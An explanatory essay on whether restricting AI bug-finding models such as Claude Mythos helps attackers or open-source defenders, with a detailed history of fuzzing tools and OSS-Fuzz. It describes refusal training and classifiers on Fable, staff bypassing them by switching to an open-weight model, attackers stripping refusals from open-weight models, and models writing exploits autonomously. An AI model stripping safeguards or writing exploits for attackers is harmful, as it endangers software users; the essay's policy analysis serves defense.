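# Does restricting AI vulnerability discovery tools favor attackers over open source defenders?

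## What is being restricted, and the two claims about it

AI vulnerability discovery tools are language models that search software for *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker can use to make the software do something it should not. The models usually do this by reading the code, running it and testing guesses about where it might break. Since April 2026 the leading AI companies have limited their strongest bug-finding models, or the full hacking abilities of those models, to users they approve. Security professionals call this *restricted access* or *gated access*, and they disagree about whether it protects software or leaves much of it undefended.

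The dispute began on April 7, 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Much of that software is open source, which means anyone may read, reuse and change the code. Its *maintainers*, often volunteers, look after a project and decide what goes into it, and they could apply for access through a separate program.

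Some outsiders thought the restriction reasonable. One was the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), though he counted himself among those for whom it was bad news. Even within the partnership, there was worry about small projects. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) that maintainers had been left to work out security on their own, and that good tools must not end up with "the few with the cash and the headcount." *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that defensive AI may improve faster than offensive AI and still not help a small project that lacks the tool, the expertise or the time to respond.

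The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, shows how hard it is to tell what a project loses without direct access to a restricted tool. anderegg.ca's *On curl and Mythos* (2026) reports that the curl team got no direct access to Mythos, but someone else ran a scan. After the team weeded out the false alarms, one low-impact vulnerability remained. So curl seems to have missed little, but its author had already spent months working through other people's AI-generated reports, and an obscure library rarely gets that sort of attention.

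### The life of a flaw

Suppose that in 2015 a volunteer adds a function to a small open source library that reads image files. The function multiplies the width and height stated in the file to calculate how much memory the image needs. If both numbers are enormous, the multiplication overflows, the program sets aside too little memory, and the rest of the image overwrites adjacent memory. Nobody notices, because ordinary photographs are never that large. Over the years, the makers of a web browser, a hospital records system and security cameras build the library into their products.

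The flaw is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An attacker who finds it can already get in by writing an *exploit*, a working program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Here the exploit would be a malformed image.

Somebody finds the flaw in May 2026. One way to find it is *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, somebody has to write a *fuzz target*, a short program that passes the generated inputs to the code under test. An AI model can instead read the multiplication, identify a possible overflow, and build an image to test for it. Two parties can also find the same vulnerability independently, which researchers call *rediscovery* or a *bug collision*. Collisions should become more common if defenders and attackers run similar models over the same public code.

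The finder in this story is an honest researcher who practices *coordinated disclosure*, which means she reports the flaw privately to the maintainers and publishes it after a fix or a set deadline. Anthropic allows at most 90 days plus a further 45 for flaws it finds itself. While the maintainers work on a fix, anyone who has rediscovered the flaw can keep using it. The library's two maintainers take six weeks because they have day jobs and the repair is fiddly. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, warns of fixes that block one way of exploiting a flaw but leave its root cause in place.

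Once the maintainers put the fix into the public code, the attacker no longer has to search for the flaw. He can compare the old version with the new one, see a new check on width and height, and work backward to the malformed image. The flaw is now an *N-day*, a vulnerability that is publicly known or fixed but still present on machines that have not updated. Two weeks later the maintainers publish a new release. The browser company ships it within days, the hospital tests it for a month in case it breaks something, and the cameras never receive it. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the *patch gap*.

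Attackers therefore have two openings, one before the fix and one after. A tool that finds flaws helps mainly with the first, while a tool that writes exploits helps with both and may help more with the second, because the fix has already revealed where the flaw is. Anthropic's technical account of its model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes the model writing N-day exploits with no human help from little more than a vulnerability's public identifier and a pointer to the code change that fixed it.

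### Three kinds of restriction

"Restricting" these tools can mean at least three different policies, but people argue about them as if they were one. An objection to one often doesn't hold for another.

Under approved-users-only access, a company decides, by application or invitation, who may use a model. Mythos Preview is the original case. A hospital's security contractor and a volunteer maintainer might both have good reasons to use it, but each would need the company's approval.

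Refusals limit what anyone can ask a model to do. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model built from the same base as the newer Mythos 5. In Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026), Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, explained that the two differ because Anthropic trained Fable to refuse offensive work and placed a classifier in front of it, a simpler program that checks each request and blocks those that look malicious. Such a filter has little information about the person making the request, so it can also block defenders. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to investigate a break-in to its systems and found that the restrictions on Anthropic's model blocked the work. Its staff switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese *open-weight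 model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the step unprecedented because the department had long advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Two weeks after the order, the department exempted certain "trusted partners" using Mythos 5, and the German broadcaster DW reported that it lifted the controls altogether about three weeks after imposing them. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model, GPT-5.6,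 to vetted partners.

Stamos organized an open letter protesting the June order. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* quotes its complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders." A day later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number of signatories at nearly 150. Signing did not necessarily mean opposing gated access, because for its first two weeks the order took Mythos away from approved defenders too, and so gave nobody a head start. Stamos himself spoke well of the programs through which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let selected defenders and open source projects use their models.

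### The claim for openness

The two sides disagree about the *offense-defense balance*, which is whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more. Those who favor openness point out that defenders own the code, so they can check it before release, which no attacker can, and that a proper repair closes a flaw to every attacker at once. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. On this view, defenders would also gain more than attackers if everyone had the same tool, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into nearly any organization by ordinary means.

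Saxe also thinks a restriction would take very little away from attackers. Attackers have reason to avoid a commercial model whose owner monitors them and can cut them off. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and an attacker can strip out their refusals and train them further for hacking. If so, a restriction delays attackers by a few months while denying maintainers the best tool they could have had.

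In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe notes that people also feared strong encryption, fuzzing and Metasploit (a public toolkit of ready-made exploits), and argues that defenders came out ahead each time. He expects progress to come from a wide range of students, hobbyists and working engineers, who need access to a model to experiment with it. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that security has become a race to detect and verify vulnerabilities, coordinate the response and distribute patches, and that an open community can divide this work while a closed vendor must do it all.

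This case rests partly on the absence of a crisis, which no longer counts for much as evidence. Saxe wrote in July that if attackers had been short of zero-days, AI would by then have brought a flood of break-ins, and it had not. On October 30, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October," Lambert, a prominent writer on open models, published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert still read the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

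### The claim for a head start

Like Saxe, Carlini and colleagues cite fuzzing and expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, though they support restriction. They recommend that projects without Mythos start scanning with public models at once. They disagree with Saxe about the transition, when, they write, attackers could have the advantage "if frontier labs aren’t careful about how they release these models."

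The image library shows why. Suppose everyone receives a powerful new model on the same morning. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next day. The library's maintainers need six weeks to write the fix and two more to release it, and the hospital needs a month after that. An attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated and can reuse the exploit against thousands of others, while each owner must install the fix separately. Supporters of restriction therefore want the owners of the most important software to get access first, so that they can find and fix old flaws before similar models spread. They do not expect the restriction to last. Anthropic said at the outset that such abilities would soon spread, and OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter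 from August 2026, describes "a limited window."

The best version of the argument for restriction relies on the gap between a model's ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to exploit them. Opus 4.6, the strongest model Anthropic sold to the public in April, was already good at finding serious vulnerabilities. But when Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Withholding Mythos would then deny a great deal to attackers and rather little to maintainers, who mostly need to find flaws. The pattern more or less still held in June. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models could build fully autonomous attack chains, while the open letter's signatories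 held that several public models, some of them Chinese, could match the bug finding Fable had done. Maintainers would still lose something, though, because defenders also use exploits to test whether a fix works, as CSET points out.

### Four facts that decide between them

Since the two camps largely agree about the destination, the argument comes down to rates, and to who is doing the work.

1. **Who uses the tool.** Openness helps the image library only if somebody runs the model on it. That need not be a maintainer. Anthropic's partners may scan open source code as well as their own, so the browser company could find the flaw while the volunteers have no access whatever.
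2. **How fast maintainers fix flaws.** A flaw that sits in a queue is still a flaw. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.
3. **How fast fixes reach users.** If the patch gap is long, each repair hands attackers a set of directions while many machines remain open.
4. **How soon attackers have an equivalent.** This sets the length of the head start. It depends on open-weight models and on stolen or misused access, and the company doing the restricting controls only part of it.

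A restriction gives a project more time to fix its flaws if it delays attackers by more than it delays the project's own discovery of those flaws. If, for example, it delays attackers by six months and the library's maintainers by two, the library gains four months, and it needs nearly three of them for repair, release and the hospital's tests. If no defender ever scans the library, the restriction only postpones the attack by six months.

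### Why open source is a special case

Anyone, including attackers, can read open source code, and *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, predicts that attackers will target it most for that reason. This disadvantage may be shrinking, since AI models are getting better at analyzing finished programs without the source code. Public code also lets well-meaning outsiders find flaws and offer fixes. Publishing the fixes is a clearer disadvantage, because open source projects often do so before most users have an update to install, while a commercial vendor can keep a fix private until the update ships.

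The people doing this work are often unpaid, and good tools can add to their workload. By spring 2026, curl's author Daniel Stenberg was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them "really good," according to remarks that Willison collected. A project's staffing also doesn't grow with its importance. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) describes libxml2, a library for reading a common data format. Commercial products and governments have used it for much of its 25 years, with little support in return. Its maintainer responded by rejecting embargoes, the agreements to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. A project like that may have no private stage of coordinated disclosure, so attackers can learn of a flaw on the same day as the one person expected to fix it.

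## What happened when fuzzing tools were published

Both sides of the dispute over Mythos cite fuzzing as a case in which defenders benefited more than attackers. Fuzzing tools have been public long enough to check this claim. The record favors defenders wherever somebody ran the tools and fixed the bugs they found, but that happened less often than the claim suggests. Fuzzing is also weak evidence about the effects of restriction, because nobody withheld the most important fuzzers from the public.

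### How a fuzzer finds a flaw

In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had his students feed random characters to the Unix operating system's standard programs. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. Purely random input rarely gets far into programs that check their input more carefully, though, because they reject it at the first check.

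*Coverage-guided fuzzing* gets past those checks by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. *Tut10: Fuzzing*, an online tutorial, has a small example: a program that crashes if its input begins with "HI!", and a fuzzer that starts from "AAAA". Suppose the program checks the three characters one at a time. The search then runs like this:

1. A person supplies a *seed*, an ordinary input to start from. Here it is AAAA.
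2. The fuzzer *mutates* the seed by changing a character or flipping a bit, and runs the program on each variant. Nearly all the variants fail the check on the first character, and the fuzzer discards them.
3. One variant, HAAA, passes that check, so the program runs code it had not run before. Instructions that the fuzzer added to the program beforehand log the new code, and the fuzzer keeps HAAA.
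4. The fuzzer mutates HAAA in turn until it hits on HIAA, which gets one check further, and keeps that as well.
5. A mutation of HIAA produces HI!A. The program crashes, and the fuzzer saves the input so that a person can reproduce the crash.

Guessing all three characters at once would take about 17 million tries on average, since each character has 256 possible values. A fuzzer that starts each try from its best input so far and changes one of the four characters at random needs about a thousand tries to find each correct character, or about three thousand in all.

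Many memory errors don't cause a crash. A program that reads past the end of its allotted memory often keeps running with whatever data it finds there. Fuzzers therefore work best with a *sanitizer*, a set of checks that the compiler builds into the program to halt it at the first illegal memory access. According to *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015), the most popular sanitizer, Address Sanitizer, makes a program about 1.8 times slower, while an older tool, Valgrind, made it about 20 times slower. The difference matters because fuzzing can involve running the program millions of times.

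### Free tools and the people who ran them

Simple fuzzers found many flaws before more advanced ones existed. Arya, in *The Evolution of Fuzzing in Finding the Unknowns*, recalls that in 2009 and 2010 Google got results from simple mutations such as flipping bits in media files. In 2010 Charlie Miller, known for breaking into Apple laptops at hacking contests, used a few lines of Python to change random bytes in ordinary documents, then opened them in common programs. He said he had found about twenty vulnerabilities in software from companies including Apple, Adobe and Microsoft. He declined to hand them over but offered to show the companies how to find them.

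Google's engineers added sanitizers in 2012 and 2013. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), written by Michał Zalewski of Google's security team, then made coverage-guided fuzzing popular. Google's libFuzzer followed. LLVM's documentation, *libFuzzer*, describes how the tool links directly to a library and sends inputs to a chosen function. Arya shows a fuzz target of about a dozen lines that passes generated bytes to libxml2, whose maintainer later rejected embargoes.

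Anyone could download these tools, and *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) lists the low barrier to using them among the reasons for fuzzing's popularity. In AFL's early days, a few enthusiasts did much of the fuzzing of open source code. Hanno Böck, a German journalist and security researcher, started the Fuzzing Project on his own laptop. He moved it to dedicated servers with support from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund that companies set up after a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. In a slide deck, *Fix all the bugs*, he wrote that AFL had found bugs in every major piece of C code that parses files. When he fuzzed OpenSSL in 2015, he found two issues that another researcher, Brian Carpenter, had already found by fuzzing it.

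### Would AFL have found Heartbleed?

Heartbleed, a disastrous flaw in OpenSSL, let an attacker read parts of a server's memory. It first appeared in a version released in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. A year later, Böck tested whether someone using AFL could have caught it sooner.

AFL could only feed files to a program, while Heartbleed lay in code that handled network messages. So Böck wrote a small program that opened an encrypted connection between two copies of OpenSSL and saved each message to a file. He could then replace the first message with a file generated by AFL. He compiled the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL with Address Sanitizer and started the fuzzer on one machine. About six hours later the fuzzer triggered Heartbleed, making OpenSSL try to read 32,768 bytes from a block of memory that held 17,736.

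Böck tried not to use what he knew of the flaw, but he knew which part of OpenSSL to test. He also conceded that AFL was barely known when Heartbleed became public and probably wasn't good enough to find it easily. Wheeler (2015), who had written an essay on how fuzzing might have caught the flaw, quoted Zalewski's reaction on a security mailing list. Zalewski was wary of such claims when other people made them for their tools, so he thought it fair to be wary of this one.

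The security company Codenomicon found Heartbleed with a fuzzer built specifically for the protocol, and Neel Mehta of Google found it separately. Both discoveries came two years after the flaw shipped.

After Böck published his result, Zalewski (2015) asked the same mailing list why nobody had done this before, and whether AFL had been too awkward to set up. Arnold (2015), of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, replied that Böck's trick of saving messages as files was clever but would not work for much beyond the opening exchange of a few protocols. AFL was free and required no permission to use, so the obstacle was the time that someone who understood OpenSSL had to spend connecting the two.

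### Browser makers and their private head starts

Makers of browser fuzzers sometimes held them back, in a way that looks much like the gated access of 2026. In 2007 Mozilla had a fuzzer called jsfunfuzz that generated scripts in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. It had found 280 bugs in Mozilla's Firefox browser, 27 of them exploitable, according to InformationWeek's *Mozilla Delivers Security Tools, Previews Firefox 3 At Black Hat* (2007). Mozilla gave the tool to Apple, Microsoft and Opera in May and published it in August, after all three had reviewed it and "were okay with the release," according to Mozilla's *JavaScript fuzzer available* (2007).

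Vendors' head start with Mozilla's JavaScript fuzzer produced few publicly visible results. On the eve of publication, *Mozilla to Release JavaScript Fuzzer for Firefox* (Vaas, 2007) reported that one company had thanked Mozilla and none had said whether the tool was useful. InternetNews' *Will Mozilla’s Fuzzer Break The Web?* reported that Opera's testers were still trying it on their products around then, and they later used it to find and patch a severe bug. At Apple, Stachowiak (2007) wrote in *JavaScript fuzzer for security testing* that the tool had found only minor bugs in WebKit, Safari's browser engine.

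Jesse Ruderman, who wrote jsfunfuzz, released it again in 2015 along with a second fuzzer, DOMFuzz. Between the two releases he had kept his work private because it found security holes in Firefox so often, which is close to the reasoning behind restricting Mythos. In *Releasing jsfunfuzz and DOMFuzz*, Ruderman (2015) counts 6,450 Firefox bugs over eleven years, 790 of them security-critical. By 2015 most of the bugs he found had been introduced recently, and Mozilla fixed the severe ones before they reached most users. Firefox had also become sturdier, and other researchers had built fuzzers as powerful as his.

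Zalewski tried a shorter delay with cross_fuzz, which tests how browsers handle web pages that refer to each other's contents. He notified the browser makers in July 2010 and published the tool on January 1, 2011. *Announcing cross_fuzz, a potential 0-day in circulation, and more* (Zalewski, 2011) reports that WebKit volunteers dealt with about two dozen crashes in the meantime. Mozilla fixed around ten, built the method into Ruderman's fuzzing system, and then found about fifty more bugs. By Zalewski's account, Microsoft acknowledged the report but was not in touch again until he wrote in December. It then quickly reproduced several exploitable crashes in Internet Explorer and asked him to postpone the release indefinitely, but he refused. Microsoft told SC Magazine, in *Microsoft upset over Google researcher's tool release*, that the July version had found nothing in Internet Explorer and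 that it first received the version that did on December 21. Either way, Internet Explorer still had exploitable faults when the tool came out, and Prince (2011) reported Microsoft's complaint that Zalewski had "amplified" the risk to users.

The benefit of early access depended on what the recipient put into it. Mozilla already had a fuzzing system and a person to run it, and made about sixty fixes in five months.

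### The Safari test

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities, ran the cleanest test of what happens after a tool becomes public. In 2017 its researcher Ivan Fratric wrote Domato, a fuzzer for the part of a browser that builds and updates web pages. Domato generates whole pages from scratch, following a grammar of valid web code that Fratric partly extracted from Chrome's source and partly edited by hand. It doesn't modify existing sample inputs or track which browser code its pages reach.

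Fratric (2017) gave each of five browsers about 100 million runs. He estimated that anyone could rent the computing power for about $1,000. He counted only security bugs that affected the version of the browser then on sale or download:

| Browser | Security bugs found, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chrome | 2 |
| Firefox | 4 |
| Internet Explorer | 4 |
| Edge | 6 |
| Safari | 17 |

Two of the bugs affected more than one browser, so the total was 31. Safari's result stood out because Chrome had used the same engine until a few years earlier. Google ran Chrome through a permanent fuzzing cluster, and Fratric uploaded Domato to it. He published Domato with his results and offered his tools to Apple. Apple got a copy when a colleague of his left Project Zero to work there.

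A year later Fratric (2018) repeated the test on Safari with the same fuzzer and the same number of runs. He found nine bugs, six of them in the released version of Safari. Six is the number to compare with the 17 found in 2017, because the 2017 count left out bugs that had not yet shipped. Safari had improved, but Fratric had reported 14 more bugs to Apple during the year, and he could not tell how many Apple would have caught without him.

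He then tested the nine bugs against older versions of the engine. Seven were more than six months old, but only one was more than a year old. So most of the old bugs that Domato could find were gone, but Apple's developers had added new ones, several of which reached customers. Apple may have run Domato. Fratric guessed that Apple did fuzz the engine but with too little computing power to catch new bugs before release. Publishing Domato did not get Apple to spend enough on a test that cost an outsider about $1,000.

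### What attackers did with public fuzzers

There is very little direct evidence of attackers using public fuzzers. The best-documented case involves cross_fuzz, before its public release. A WebKit developer accidentally leaked the fuzzer's web address, and Google's search engine indexed the files. In late December 2010, Zalewski noticed that someone at an IP address in China had searched for two Internet Explorer functions specific to one of the unpatched flaws, when nothing else online mentioned that flaw. The visitor seemed not to know about cross_fuzz and downloaded every accessible file. Zalewski considered this strong evidence that the visitor had found the flaw independently. If he was right, a third party found the vulnerability without the tool, then obtained the tool despite the restriction. But that is a lot to infer from a search log, and Microsoft said it knew of no attacks.

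Attackers have no reason to say how they found a flaw, and an exploit caught in use doesn't show whether its author found the flaw with AFL, with a private fuzzer or by reading the code. Government teams sometimes publish about their methods. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, whose authors include Zechariah Clark of the US Navy, describes an assembly-line process in which a team looks over many programs before studying any in depth. However, it is about organizing bug hunters and doesn't document attacks.

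Fratric suggests that skilled attackers might avoid public fuzzers because anyone else can find the same bugs with the same tool. Such bugs are likely to be short-lived, and well-funded attackers want bugs that last. This supports openness, provided someone else is actually running the tool. Fratric still considered the bugs dangerous, and to show this he turned one of the six Safari bugs into an exploit that ran his own code inside the browser. The exploit couldn't escape the browser's *sandbox*, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, but he noted that an attacker could still use such a bug to steal data belonging to other websites. A criminal spreading malware could do a lot of damage even with an unreliable exploit.

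### The same fuzzer with different budgets

Nobody can observe attackers directly, but researchers can estimate what a rich or poor attacker should expect to find. Marcel Böhme, a software researcher, and Brandon Falk, a security consultant, did this in *Fuzzing* (2020), drawing on more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open source programs with AFL and libFuzzer. They found that rediscovering a known bug takes little computing power, while finding a new one takes steadily more.

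If each generated input has a chance *p* of triggering a particular flaw, the chance of finding that flaw within *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rare flaw this is roughly *n* × *p* at first, so doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the chance of finding it in a given time. In the data, 512 times the computing power cut the time needed to expose the same set of vulnerabilities from nearly six hours to under a minute.

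The total number of flaws found behaves differently, because programs tend to have a few flaws that turn up quickly and a very large number that almost never do. Suppose a library has ten flaws. The easiest turns up once in a million inputs, and each of the others turns up half as often as the one before, down to once in 512 million. A defender who runs 64 million inputs should find about seven. If she fixes them, an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on the same number of inputs should find about one that she missed. With eight times as many inputs, he should find two or three. But if nobody has ever fuzzed the library, an attacker should find one or two flaws with only a million inputs.

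Böhme and Falk give a larger example. Google has stopped finding new bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses a hundred times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker would then need 250 million machines to find five more. They put the chance that an attacker with only twice Google's machines finds even one at 15% or less. That looks too low by their own rule, since if a hundredfold increase brings five bugs, a doubling should bring about three-quarters of a bug. Their broader conclusion still holds: if a defender searches first and fixes the bugs found, an attacker using the same fuzzer needs more and more machines to find each additional bug.

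Böhme and Falk's numbers rest on a large simplification. They imitated doubling the machines by halving the recorded times, rather than actually running thousands of machines. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated fuzzers sped up more than in proportion to the number of machines, and suggests that this may undermine the law. Such a speed-up would mean that each new bug took less computing to find, but later bugs would presumably still take more than earlier ones.

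The assumption that both sides have the same fuzzer matters more. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, Cornelius Aschermann replied that better ways of mutating inputs and tracking progress could cut costs "by orders of magnitude." Codenomicon's special-purpose fuzzer is one example of a better tool. An attacker with a better tool can easily find new bugs, and a defender's months of work with the old one offer limited protection. People fear roughly the same thing from a new AI model.

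Budgets also affect which software an attacker would choose. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) finds that fuzzing many programs briefly yields bugs faster than fuzzing a few at length, because returns fall the longer a program is fuzzed. An attacker who doesn't care which program he breaks therefore has good reason to start with those nobody has tested, which puts a small open source library in a worse position than Chrome.

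### Did defenders win?

Defenders industrialized fuzzing, and the popular account is that they came out ahead. Böhme and Falk report that Google had run fuzzers continuously on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in more than 160 open source projects. Fratric wrote that by 2017 his kind of test found significantly fewer bugs in most browsers than it had several years earlier.

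It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from fuzzing, because browser makers were also changing how their programs handled memory and limiting what an attacker could do after a break-in. When Fratric switched off one such protection in Microsoft's browsers, far more bugs appeared. Ruderman credited both years of fuzzing and changes to Firefox's architecture. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson favor this other kind of defense. NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off* summarizes their view that guardrails and automated patching will not be enough against cheap AI attacks, and that lasting safety requires programming languages that prevent memory errors, sandboxes and mathematical proofs that code is correct.

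Attackers also kept finding flaws that the industrial fuzzers had missed. In 2023 somebody exploited a zero-day in libwebp, an image-reading library built into many browsers and apps. Hasnain's *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* quotes researchers who concluded that routine automated fuzzing could not effectively find some bugs of this kind, which needed long, specially designed campaigns. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* points out that fuzzing never found all the bugs in OpenSSL and that brokers pay more for exploits than before, up to $9 million for a way into an iPhone. AISLE sells AI security tools, so it has an interest in many bugs being left to find. The higher prices also support the opposite view, because they suggest that breaking in has become harder for anyone who has to buy an exploit.

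This evidence doesn't show what would have happened if the tools had stayed private. AFL and libFuzzer were free to everyone, and the export controls on hacking software that dozens of governments agreed to in 2013 exempted software already in the public domain. The private browser fuzzers don't allow a clean comparison, because their developers withheld them for different lengths of time and from different people, while rivals were writing their own. Chrome and Safari come closest to a natural experiment, because their engines had recently been a single engine and the same fuzzer was available to both. But they differed in how intensively their owners ran fuzzers, not in who could get them. A ban on fuzzers would have been nearly impossible to enforce anyway, because people could easily write their own. Charlie Miller's took a few lines of Python.

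## What free fuzzing services did for open source projects

AFL and libFuzzer were free, but somebody still had to write the fuzz targets, pay for the machines and deal with the crashes. In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that took over part of that work for open source projects. Its public bug reports, which now cover ten years, are the best record of what happens when defenders get help with fuzzing as well as the tools. Maintainers fixed most of the bugs it found, usually within days. But the service did much less for projects whose maintainers had little time for it, and attackers have exploited at least two flaws in code that Google's fuzzers were already testing.

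### How the service works for a maintainer

Suppose the two maintainers of the image library want to join OSS-Fuzz. According to Google's *Accepting New Projects*, a project must have a significant user base or be critical to the world's computing infrastructure, and its contact must be an established contributor to the code. The library qualifies because a web browser depends on it. The maintainers write a fuzz target that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the function that opens an image, and add instructions for building the library. According to *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz*, Google would also like them to supply sample images as seeds and a dictionary of the format's keywords, and to keep the targets in the library's own repository.

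After that, ClusterFuzz, the system that runs the fuzzers on Google's machines, does most of the work:

1. It builds the library's newest code, by default once a day, and fuzzes it with sanitizers switched on.
2. When the program crashes, ClusterFuzz checks whether it has seen the bug before and cuts the input down to a small one that still causes the crash.
3. It looks for the change that introduced the bug by repeated halving, a step that Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, describe in detail. If the library crashes today and did not crash 64 changes ago, ClusterFuzz tests the version in the middle, then the middle of whichever half contains the culprit. Six tests are enough to reach a single change.
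4. It files a private report with the type of crash, the input and the suspect changes, and notifies the maintainers.
5. It keeps running the same input on later versions. Once the crash stops, ClusterFuzz marks the bug as fixed and closes the report.

The report stays private for at most 90 days, though Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* allow up to 14 more if the maintainers have already scheduled a release. Reports of bugs fixed early now seem to become public sooner than they used to. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes a wait of up to 30 days after the fix, which gave developers time to distribute it quietly. Under the workflow in Google's *Architecture*, the report becomes public once ClusterFuzz has verified the fix, while under the guidelines it becomes public when the fix is released. The image library needs two weeks to turn a fix into a release,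 so if the report were published at verification, anyone could spend those two weeks downloading an image that crashes every installed copy.

### How many bugs, and how old they were

Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service covered 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, one of which an outside researcher had also found. According to the service's home page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, it had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. Those are the latest official totals, but Kato and colleagues put the number of projects at 1,320 in August 2025.

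Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 public bug reports from 316 projects, filed between May 2016 and October 2020. When maintainers fixed a bug, the median time from report to verified fix was 5.3 days, and they met the 90-day deadline in 90% of cases. They fixed the most dangerous kind, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, in a median of 2.8 days. ClusterFuzz typically caught new bugs within five days of their introduction.

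*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023), a larger study, found that bugs survive much longer. Across 44,102 reports from 562 projects, the median bug had been in the code for 324 days when somebody fixed it, though the fix came a median of two days after detection. This figure is far higher than Ding and Le Goues's five days mostly because the two studies measured from different points. Ding and Le Goues counted from the version where the crash first appeared in ClusterFuzz, while Keller and colleagues used each project's history to trace the bug to the change that introduced it. For 47% of the bugs they traced, that change was older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. So the service usually catches new mistakes quickly, and the long lifespans come largely from old flaws that were in the code before anyone fuzzed it.

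*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions across 878 projects, each with at least a year of coverage data. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, and the second did so in 20%. By the 26th session the rate had dropped below 5%, and it then hovered around 2%. The early bugs took little computing to find, as Böhme and Falk's calculations predict for code that nobody has fuzzed.

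Fixing old bugs did not clearly lead developers to write fewer new ones. Keller and colleagues found that bug reports declined over time in 94.6% of projects, but when they excluded bugs that predated OSS-Fuzz, the share fell to 51.9%, about what chance would produce. The projects were also growing, so a flat rate of bug reports may hide some improvement. Either way, a project that stops fuzzing once its old bugs are found will accumulate new ones.

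### Reports that nobody acted on

The short fix times cover only the bugs that somebody fixed. Ding and Le Goues found that 22% of the public bugs had no verified fix, and that half of these had been open for more than 437 days. Including bugs that maintainers fixed late, about three in ten were still unfixed when the deadline passed and OSS-Fuzz published a report with an input that triggers the crash.

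Most of these were probably of little use to an attacker. About half of the unfixed bugs were *flaky*, meaning the crash does not reliably recur when someone reruns the input, so a maintainer can do little with it. Of the reproducible bugs, 12% stayed unfixed, and timeouts and memory exhaustion were more likely than other kinds to go unfixed. Those can make a program hang or stop, but they don't by themselves let an attacker take it over.

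Still, an unfixed bug can keep a fuzzer from finding others. If a program crashes at the same early point on nearly every input, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code behind it. ClusterFuzz labels such bugs *fuzz blockers*, with a request that maintainers fix them promptly. Maintainers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 for similar bugs. Fuzz blockers are also the easiest bugs for an outsider to find, because they turn up so often (ClusterFuzz found them in a median of 0.6 days). They made up 13% of the bugs that, like Heartbleed, let a program read past the end of its memory.

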